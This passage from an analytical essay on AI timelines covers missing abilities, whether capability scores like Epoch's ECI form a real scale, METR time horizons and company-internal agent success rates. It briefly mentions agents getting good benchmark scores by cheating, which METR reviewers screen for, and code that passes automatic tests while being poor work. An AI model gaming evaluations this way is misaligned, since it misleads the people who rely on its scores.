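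Requiring several abilities also makes early dates less likely. If five abilities are necessary and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, provided they arrive independently. If automated AI research delivered them together, the chance could be close to 80%. Adding abilities to the list can lower this chance but never raise it, so each addition needs to be justified.

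Kirgis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the pace of research, using a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the overall speed-up factor is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* at 100, automating 90% of the work makes the whole about 9 times faster, and automating 99% makes it about 50 times faster. If only 90% is automated, even infinitely fast AI could not make the whole more than 10 times faster. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few per cent of the work, where critics expect the judgement tasks to be.

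This argument works only if the ability is both missing and necessary for superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* describes AI in 2025 as lacking many of the core capabilities essential for "human-like general intelligence". But an AI might become superintelligent by means quite unlike a human's. Even Marcus doesn't require every ability on his list, since Brundage could win their bet with an AI that failed completely at novels and screenplays.

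### Can other strengths make up for a missing one?

Chess is the standard example of a machine compensating for a missing ability. Dreyfus thought that strong play needed a human tolerance for ambiguity, because what counts as danger on the board depends on the whole position. IBM's Deep Blue had nothing like this tolerance, but it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Today's AI has further advantages of this sort, such as speed, enormous knowledge and the ability to run in thousands of copies.

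Whether many attempts can replace good judgement depends largely on how well someone can check the results. If an AI has a good idea in 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one, and in chess or software a quick check can often pick it out. If the check is instead a judge who accepts 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, only about 8% of the accepted ideas will be good, and more attempts won't improve that proportion. Replacing judgement with many attempts is therefore most plausible for checkable tasks, where agents are already strong, and much less certain for the tasks that critics emphasise. It won't work for any task on which the AI never has a good idea.

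### The critics' record

Critics have confidently named missing abilities before. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel argued that machines alone would never match a competent human translator. In his example, a boy finds his toy box and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could use such knowledge to choose the right meaning. Current language models choose it easily, and in 2021 Mitchell listed translation among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

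The second example took two months instead of decades. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought that making them work would take another decade. In December he tried the new coding agents and wrote of a "powerful alien tool" that was shaking his profession. Wiblin, who had also expected slower progress, found no advance on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. More data and computing had made agents useful anyway, so the critics were wrong that useful agents had to wait for this ability, though they were right that it was missing.

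These cases are a reason to be wary of claims that AI will never do something, but they were picked because the critics lost. A fair count would include abilities that are still missing, such as continual learning. Optimists have a poor record on dates too. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Bar-Hillel was right that good machine translation wasn't close. Critics have generally done better when they disputed a near date than when they declared something impossible.

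### Predictions that could fail

Vague claims about missing abilities are hard to refute, so they need tests that people agree on beforehand. *hurtling through 2026* shows one way to do this by scoring predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A harder one was that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired existing game.

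Each claimed lack involves two predictions, one about whether the ability will stay absent and one about what AI can achieve without it.

| Claimed lack | Named by | It is no longer missing if | It was not necessary if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement in open-ended research | Kirgis and colleagues | Experts accept agents' papers on a wide range of unpublished questions | AI research accelerates several-fold and yields new methods while such papers still fail |
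| A self-sustaining feedback loop | Naam | Progress keeps accelerating for years without faster growth in chips or staff | AI far exceeds the best humans after steady progress |
| The abilities in the bet | Marcus and Brundage | Judges pass AI on eight tasks by the end of 2027 | AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every other field while failing three or more tasks |
| Continual learning | Patel | After six months in a firm, an agent matches long-serving staff and keeps its old skills | Agents that start afresh each day from written notes match those staff |
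| Learning from few examples | Kokotajlo and Lifland | A model learns an unfamiliar skill from as few cases as a human apprentice | A model that needs thousands of times more cases overtakes experts by generating its own practice |

Most of these tests still have no deadline or judge, but Marcus's bet has both and closes at the end of 2027, the year Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. If that researcher arrives while AI still fails at the novels, the screenplays and one other task, Marcus will win the bet, but those abilities will have proved unnecessary for automating AI research.

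## The case that no percentage can state the distance

Marcus and Brundage's bet depends on whether AI passes eight of their ten tasks. Passing eight would not show that an AI was 80% of the way to passing all ten, because the last two might need more progress than the first eight combined. Some writers apply this point to AI progress as a whole. They argue that nobody has a scale for measuring the remaining gap, and they take no side on whether it is small or whether abilities are missing.

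*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes this case most fully. Gregory Lewis wrote the essay in August as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought. He starts from two popular graphs. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. It rises in a fairly straight line. The other shows the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. It curves steeply upwards. The first graph suggests that AI is improving steadily, and the second suggests that an explosion in capability is approaching. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same graph with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that neither axis measures capability.

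### What a percentage needs

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as one from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because Celsius has its zero at the freezing point of water for convenience. Saying that one amount is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. Temperature in kelvins, length, time and money are all measured on ratio scales.

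Exam marks are a ratio scale when they only count correct answers, but as a measure of mathematical ability they are usually ordinal at best, meaning that they only rank people. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 and Ben gets 4, Ann is probably better at maths. Her mark is 50% higher than his, and her odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times his (6 to 4 against 4 to 6), but neither figure is a credible ratio of their abilities.

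A percentage of the way is a share of a distance. If *a* is the start, *b* the end and *x* the present position, then

share = (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Water heated from 20°C to 60°C is halfway to 100°C, whether measured in Celsius, Fahrenheit or kelvin. The fraction is the same because each scale has equal steps and both ends are fixed. Without a starting point, the percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. The same 60°C is 60% of the boiling point in Celsius, 66% in Fahrenheit and 89% in kelvin.

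A claim that AI is 90% of the way to superintelligence therefore needs a fixed endpoint, equal steps and a meaningful zero. GPT-4 can serve as the zero if the claim is about progress since GPT-4, but a claim about the share of all intelligence needs a true zero, meaning no capability at all.

The equal steps are hard to find. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that when the index was launched, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose a forecaster starts at 130 points, puts today's best model at 160 and guesses that superintelligence begins at 190. By the ECI, AI is halfway there. At that rate, the first 30 points are six doublings, which multiply the time horizon by 64, and the full 60 points would multiply it by 4,096. Measured by the time horizon, the same progress covers (64 − 1) / (4,096 − 1), or about 1.5%, of the distance.

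### From a score to what people care about

Lewis divides the inference into two steps. The first goes from a measurement to the thing measured, for example from Ann's marks to her skill at answering that kind of question. The second goes from the thing measured to what people care about, here mathematics. Both steps can be loose if the conclusion is only that Ann is probably better than Ben, but they must be almost exact if it is about how much better she is.

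A percentage can sometimes describe a gap in ability. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. A stopwatch can time a footballer's sprint just as accurately, but footballing ability isn't proportional to speed. Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster than an ordinary professional, although the best players' career earnings and trophy counts can be at least ten times those of the rest.

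The value of a given gain in score also depends heavily on the job. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 90% of the time is as useless as one that manages 50%, and nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a per cent. By contrast, a system that succeeded in even a few per cent of its attempts at scientific breakthroughs would already be transformative.

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, applies this to FrontierMath, whose main set has 300 problems. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If the next model solves 60 more, it may be far more capable, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required. It can even be unclear which of two models is better. In December 2025 one Gemini 3 model seemed to solve about 40% of the main set and 20% of a harder set, while another solved 60% and 5%. Lizka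 therefore rejects using benchmark scores to claim that AI is some "fraction of the way to AGI".

### How Epoch computes the ECI

The ECI is a serious attempt to do better than any one benchmark. It combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, "stitches" the results together wherever they overlap. Epoch uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

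score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores.

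The ECI's zero and the size of its points are conventions. Only the difference between capability and difficulty affects a predicted score, so Epoch could add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by ten and divide the slopes by ten, without changing any prediction. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an earlier version of the index, GPT-5 scored 2.7. The ECI also has no maximum, so a score of 160 cannot be expressed as a percentage.

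Epoch AI agrees that the absolute values mean nothing, but it claims that the steps are equal, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes that the steps are equal.

His objection is easiest to see with one benchmark that has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88%. Solving the equation for capability gives ln(score / (1 − score)), which puts the models at about −1, 0 and +2. The second gap is therefore twice as large as the first. That ratio comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose because it is the convention. Statisticians call such a curve a link function, and others would space the same three models differently:

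| Link function | How far the 50% model is from the 27% model towards the 88% model |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 33% |
| Straight line | 38% |
| Lopsided, slow to approach 100%: exp(−exp(−*x*)) | 27% |
| Its mirror image, quick to approach 100%: 1 − exp(−exp(*x*)) | 41% |

All four keep the models in the same order, but they differ far more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. On the logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 88%, while on the straight line it is almost nothing.

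Lewis doesn't think this choice alone ruins the index. In Epoch's own comparison, a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about equally well. The choice mostly affects fine detail and would leave the broad trend much the same. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order.

He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Under this assumption, going from 27% to 50% is the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%, whether the test covers science or software. Without it, the data determine only the order of the models. Epoch's published uncertainty ranges don't cover this problem, because Epoch calculates them assuming that the curve is right. On 1 September 2026, the highest score in its data was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% range of 159.3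 to 165.8.

Epoch's method implied that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that sparse data on early models may explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump feel smaller. Lewis thinks the intervals between scores are artefacts of the modelling, in which case there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

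### Tests that follow the models

A test that every current model passes, or every one fails, can't be used to compare them. Designers therefore build benchmarks around what current and near-future models can almost do, so a trend in scores may partly reflect changes in the tests. Suppose AI progress slowed, but each new benchmark separated models within a narrower range of ability. Scores would still climb quickly on each benchmark, and the combined index might keep rising steadily. Item response theory can distinguish this from real progress only if all the benchmarks share the same curve.

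Lewis suspects that something similar happened in 2024. In September of that year, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared in 2024, and reasoning models are especially good at these tasks. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the newer tests measure reasoning more than the older ones did, the index now measures something partly different, and steady progress could look like acceleration. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

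Time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which seems to confirm the change. Lewis replies that METR's tasks come largely from two collections, one of short tasks and one of longer tasks, and that the growth speeds up at about the point where models finish the first and move on to the second. The two measures may therefore share a flaw.

This is a rival explanation, and Lewis calls the evidence for it far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks might have steeper slopes that Epoch's method handles correctly. The older ones might also look shallow because most models in the data now score near the top of them. Lewis didn't refit the index on only older or only newer benchmarks, because he expected the smaller dataset to hide even a real change in trend.

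### What forecasters reply

The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. One reader commented there that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. A few comments there and elsewhere defend forecasts that do not need a scale of capability.

Some forecasts need only a reliable pattern. A commenter on *the length of horizons*, a post about the time-horizon measure, compares the measure's trend to scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training grows. Neither has a basis in first principles, but both have seemed robust. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Lewis's essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, asked whether any relevant measure was failing to improve, and thought that if none was, the exact shape of the curve usually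 wouldn't matter. Another reader offered the quality of AI writing as an exception.

This is a good defence of extending a trend in its own units. A forecaster who expects time horizons to reach a month by a certain date can be proven right or wrong. To turn that into a forecast of superintelligence, they also have to name the time horizon at which superintelligence begins. Lewis points out that only this threshold then connects the measurement to what people care about.

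Game results can do more than rank players. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength *s* beats one of strength *t* with probability *s* / (*s* + *t*). Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, and a player of strength zero always loses, so strength is a ratio scale. Chess ratings are a logarithm of strength. But even in chess, the threshold for superintelligence depends on whether we measure the gap between players in rating or in strength. AI Futures' rule, that a superintelligence must beat the best human by twice that person's lead over the median professional, gave a rating of 3,550 in the earlier example. If the median professional, a grandmaster rated 2,500, has strength 1, the best player, at 2,850, has about 7.5. The same rule applied to strength then requires 7.5 + 2 × 6.5 = 20.5, which is a rating of only about 3,025.

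Most work isn't a contest. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding competitions has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it 1,000 times better at writing software.

Capability has no natural unit, but other quantities do. Lizka is more comfortable with agents' profits, studies of how much faster people work with AI, and time horizons, which are measured in minutes. Lewis thinks money is the least bad summary because it shows what an improvement is worth to somebody. But a natural unit doesn't make a trend safe to extend. A commenter on Lewis's essay agreed that revenue is a "pretty nice number", then noted that its trend implied Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

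It also doesn't turn the quantity into a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes at a 50% success rate, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to those minutes, that one upgrade would have added more ability than the entire previous history of AI. Lewis suggests taking the logarithm, because people also need exponentially more time as tasks get harder. This removes the absurd result, but it also removes the exponential curve that makes the graph so striking.

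A commenter who runs the company Q16 proposed replacing distance with probability. Q16 has a panel judge how close AI is to a defined threshold and combines the answers into a number from 0 to 1. Probability has a proper scale, but a 90% probability that AI will reach a threshold soon does not mean that AI has covered 90% of the distance to it. The commenter accepted that defining the threshold brings back the same difficulty and called that part unsolved.

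Lewis leaves room for a better measure in future. Early thermometers also gave different readings, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and scientists reached a common scale by repeatedly improving both theory and instruments. AI should be easier to study than human intelligence in some ways, since researchers can reset a model and test it as often as they like. But the mercury and alcohol scales had nearly the same shape, whereas one popular measure of AI rises in a straight line and another rises exponentially. His argument is therefore strong against any percentage derived from today's measures, but weaker against the possibility of ever finding one.

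### Which claims survive

| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This model is more capable than that one | Usually | It needs only an order, though models with different strengths may not have one |
| An AI company will prefer AI to all its human researchers during 2027 | Yes | It is an event with a date |
| AI help lets a company reach the same research result 1.7 times faster | Yes | Time has equal steps and a true zero, even if the estimate is wrong |
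| AI software needs half as much computing for the same result | Yes | Computing is countable, but half the computing doesn't mean twice the ability |
| Progress sped up in 2024, judging by the ECI alone | Only with the assumption of equal steps | Changes in the tests could produce the same curve |
| Coding agents are 90% of the way to superintelligence | No | It has no agreed zero, endpoint or equal steps |

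Rejecting the percentages therefore doesn't refute the case that the gap is small. Lifland and colleagues can be right about 2027 even if there is no scale of intelligence. The critics don't need a scale either, because they name abilities and tests.

"Most of the way", without a number, is harder to dismiss. It means that the gap already covered is larger than the gap that remains, and Lewis grants that people can compare very unequal gaps without a proper scale. For instance, they can see that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. But they can see this because they know all three countries, and nobody has seen a superintelligence.

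Forecasters could instead measure the remaining work, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did when they estimated how long people would need for each step without AI. Their main estimates for the three steps beyond the superhuman coder were 4, 19 and 95 years, a total of 118. By that measure, an AI company that had gone from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would have covered about 3% of the distance to superintelligence. By the calendar dates in the same forecast, it would have covered 4 months out of 13, or 31%. Either percentage is legitimate if the forecaster gives the unit, because years have equal steps and a true zero. Neither is precise, however, and the 3% becomes about 16% or practically zero at the two ends of the forecast's 80% range for the last step.

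## Can agents carry long tasks through?

The best-known measure of what agents can do also uses human working time. METR, the evaluator whose report on Anthropic brought the November forecasts forward, publishes time horizons for leading models. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Research projects at an AI company can last for months, so an automated researcher would have to handle tasks that long and succeed much more often than half the time.

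### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The procedure starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The January 2026 version of the set has 228 tasks, and a program scores each result.

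METR then pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

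Next, the agent attempts every task six times, with the same instructions and a limit on how long it can go on. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by cheating. METR finally fits a logistic curve to the results. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Each doubling of a task's length therefore reduces the odds of success by the same factor. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). On the curve through those two points, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.57. GPT-5's odds of success are 4 to 1 on a 25-minute task, 1 to 1 on a 137-minute task, and 0.57 to 1, or a 36% chance, on a 274-minute task.

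### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes a human, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can take over someone's working day. METR compares its contractors to new hires, who have the instructions but don't know the project. A programmer who has maintained the code for years would finish many of the tasks sooner. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

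The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, though they take a thousand hours in total, because a thousand people could each solve one.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that an agent always solves half of them and never the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5's results fell between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always solved could rely on it for some two-hour jobs.

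### The trend and the November update

The original study found that the leading model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released from 2023 onwards, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a shorter doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months. Horizons rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

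That last figure has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this much too low. The interval is wide because the collection had few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

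On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The longer tasks were badly needed, but METR estimated how long they would take people, so the new part of the scale depends more on expert opinion than the old part.

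The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the doubling time could be wrong.

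The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task collection in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects how much weight the early part of the trend deserves, but it matters much less for judging what a model with a 12-hour horizon can do.

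### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would accept a coin toss on every job, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more for most work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every second. Its 50% horizon *T* is then a half-life, and its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

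*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving for *t* gives *t* = *T* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

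METR's figures for GPT-5 don't fit this pattern. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, not 25.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon with a constant failure rate | GPT-5's horizon on METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

GPT-5 isn't unusual in this. In METR's original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. The bottom row is an extrapolation either way. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

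The logistic curve predicts a lower chance of success than Ord's constant-failure-rate curve on short tasks, but a higher one on long tasks. For GPT-5 on an eight-hour task, it predicts about 27%, against 9% on Ord's curve. One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, perhaps because the worst misunderstandings happen early. Ord now concludes that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

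Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his original essay. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its 50% horizon for the whole collection is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20, a ratio of 0.21, because the hard tasks lower its success rate on short jobs and the easy ones raise it on long jobs. Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a logistic curve is always compatible with constant failure rates that differ from task to task. GPT-5 meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.18.

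Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, four successful attempts at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a four-hour task with the same rate. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Within Zhao's model, this means doubling a task's length roughly triples the accumulated risk, so failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, the opposite of what Ord now believes.

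That result depends on the first hour of a ten-hour task being no harder than a one-hour task, but Zhao found that it can be harder. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The main cause seemed to be that the longer version gave the models longer lists to read.

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether agents get more or less reliable as they work. METR's figures do rule out a single half-life for the whole collection, and therefore any simple rule for converting a 50% horizon into a 99% one.

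A task's structure also affects how quickly success rates fall as the task gets longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, because one wrong edit spoiled every later step however well the model reasoned afterwards. It fell more slowly on tasks where an error did less damage. Passing at the usual test length was almost no help in predicting performance twenty steps later. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that a single mistake rarely has serious consequences in METR's tasks, though it sometimes does in real projects. How much this matters depends on whether agents notice and repair their errors.

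### Delegated work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish results for the work their own staff hand to agents. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is consistent with OpenAI's September claim about tasks of a few days, since an agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task may still fail at most three-hour ones.

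The kind of task mattered as well as the length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Coding is supposed to be what these agents do best, so this result is a reason not to assume that one horizon applies to all software work.

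*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures with the benchmarks. Naam, who has doubts about an intelligence explosion, used OpenAI's report and Google's published data on its Gemini 4 Argon model. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. At 80% success, the estimates for comparable models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by factors of 111 and 114.

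He also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The estimates for comparable models would then be between six and seven hours. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

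Naam considers the objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

The conversion from index scores to hours would have to be badly wrong, not just noisy, to account for the whole gap. A factor of 33 is five doublings of the horizon, or about 25 points at roughly five points per doubling. Epoch's 90% range for its highest-scoring model was only about three points either side. The index is still a weak part of the comparison, because a small error in a score becomes a large error in hours, and the conversion extends to task lengths for which METR has hardly any human timings.

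Anthropic's lead explains less. Its Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's data on 1 September, which may be why the ratio for the best model is so much larger. But that lead can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, which compare each company with models like its own. Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents do better on the company's own work.

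The most serious objection is that some tasks are impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to speed up code that can't go any faster. If 20% of delegated tasks are like that, no agent has an 80% horizon. If 15% are, success can't exceed 85% at any length. On a curve about as steep as GPT-5's, that cap makes the 80% horizon nearly six times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about a third shorter.

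OpenAI's figures seem to show something of this kind. Its agents succeed at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. Their 80% horizon is 12 minutes, less than a tenth as long. That ratio is much lower than GPT-5's on METR's tasks. Whatever the cause, agents at OpenAI fail at many short tasks that one would expect them to manage, given their success on long ones. The 50% horizons would make a better comparison than the 80% horizons Naam chose, and would probably show a smaller but still large gap.

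### What could produce the gap

Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which biases them towards tidy work. METR largely agrees. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) made that comparison on open-source software projects. METR read every task and was confident that agents could solve them without private information, so the drop came from the stricter standard. Code can pass its tests and still lack documentation, or be written so awkwardly that nobody wants to maintain it.

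Missing context can affect both how long a task takes a person and how well an agent does it. METR's hours are the times taken by contractors who are new to the project. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, a job that takes a newcomer four hours and an insider one hour would be a four-hour task for METR and a one-hour task at OpenAI, even though the agent has done the same work. The agent is also a newcomer, and in a company it often lacks facts that everyone else knows, such as which dataset has errors or why the team abandoned an approach last year. METR's instructions, by contrast, are supposed to include everything the agent needs.

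Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. Researchers may hand over only the jobs they expect to go well, which would make the agents look more capable than they are. With short jobs the effect could easily be the reverse. Explaining a simple ten-minute job can take nearly as long as doing it, so researchers may do it themselves and give the agent a ten-minute job that has already gone wrong twice. This would lower success on short tasks in particular, and those determine the 80% horizon. People also hand over harder work as agents improve. Success at a given length would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability, which could partly explain the slow growth between June and October.

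It also matters whether success includes tasks completed with human help. A researcher who corrects one sentence in an agent's plan and gets three hours of work back has gained a great deal, but the agent hasn't completed the task unassisted. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that such help was common on the longer tasks in OpenAI's September figures.

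Invented but plausible numbers show how large these effects could be. If insiders are four times as fast as METR's contractors, the horizon in insiders' hours is a quarter as long. If 15% of delegated tasks are also impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a further factor of nearly six. Together, these effects would account for a factor of about 23 out of the 33 that Naam found for OpenAI. Nobody has published measurements to replace these guesses.

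The explanations have different consequences for the distance to an automated researcher. A human team would also fail at impossible tasks, so those failures don't show a weakness in the agents. Missing context is a real obstacle, although better records might remove some of it without a better model. Poor work that passes automatic tests is the most worrying for the short route, because companies use such tests to train agents, and more of the same training might not fix it. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what staff at these two companies can hand to an agent without checking on it. But that doesn't show that the agents' underlying ability is 33 times lower than METR's method suggests, or that it is growing as slowly as the internal figures.

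### A demonstration that would settle it

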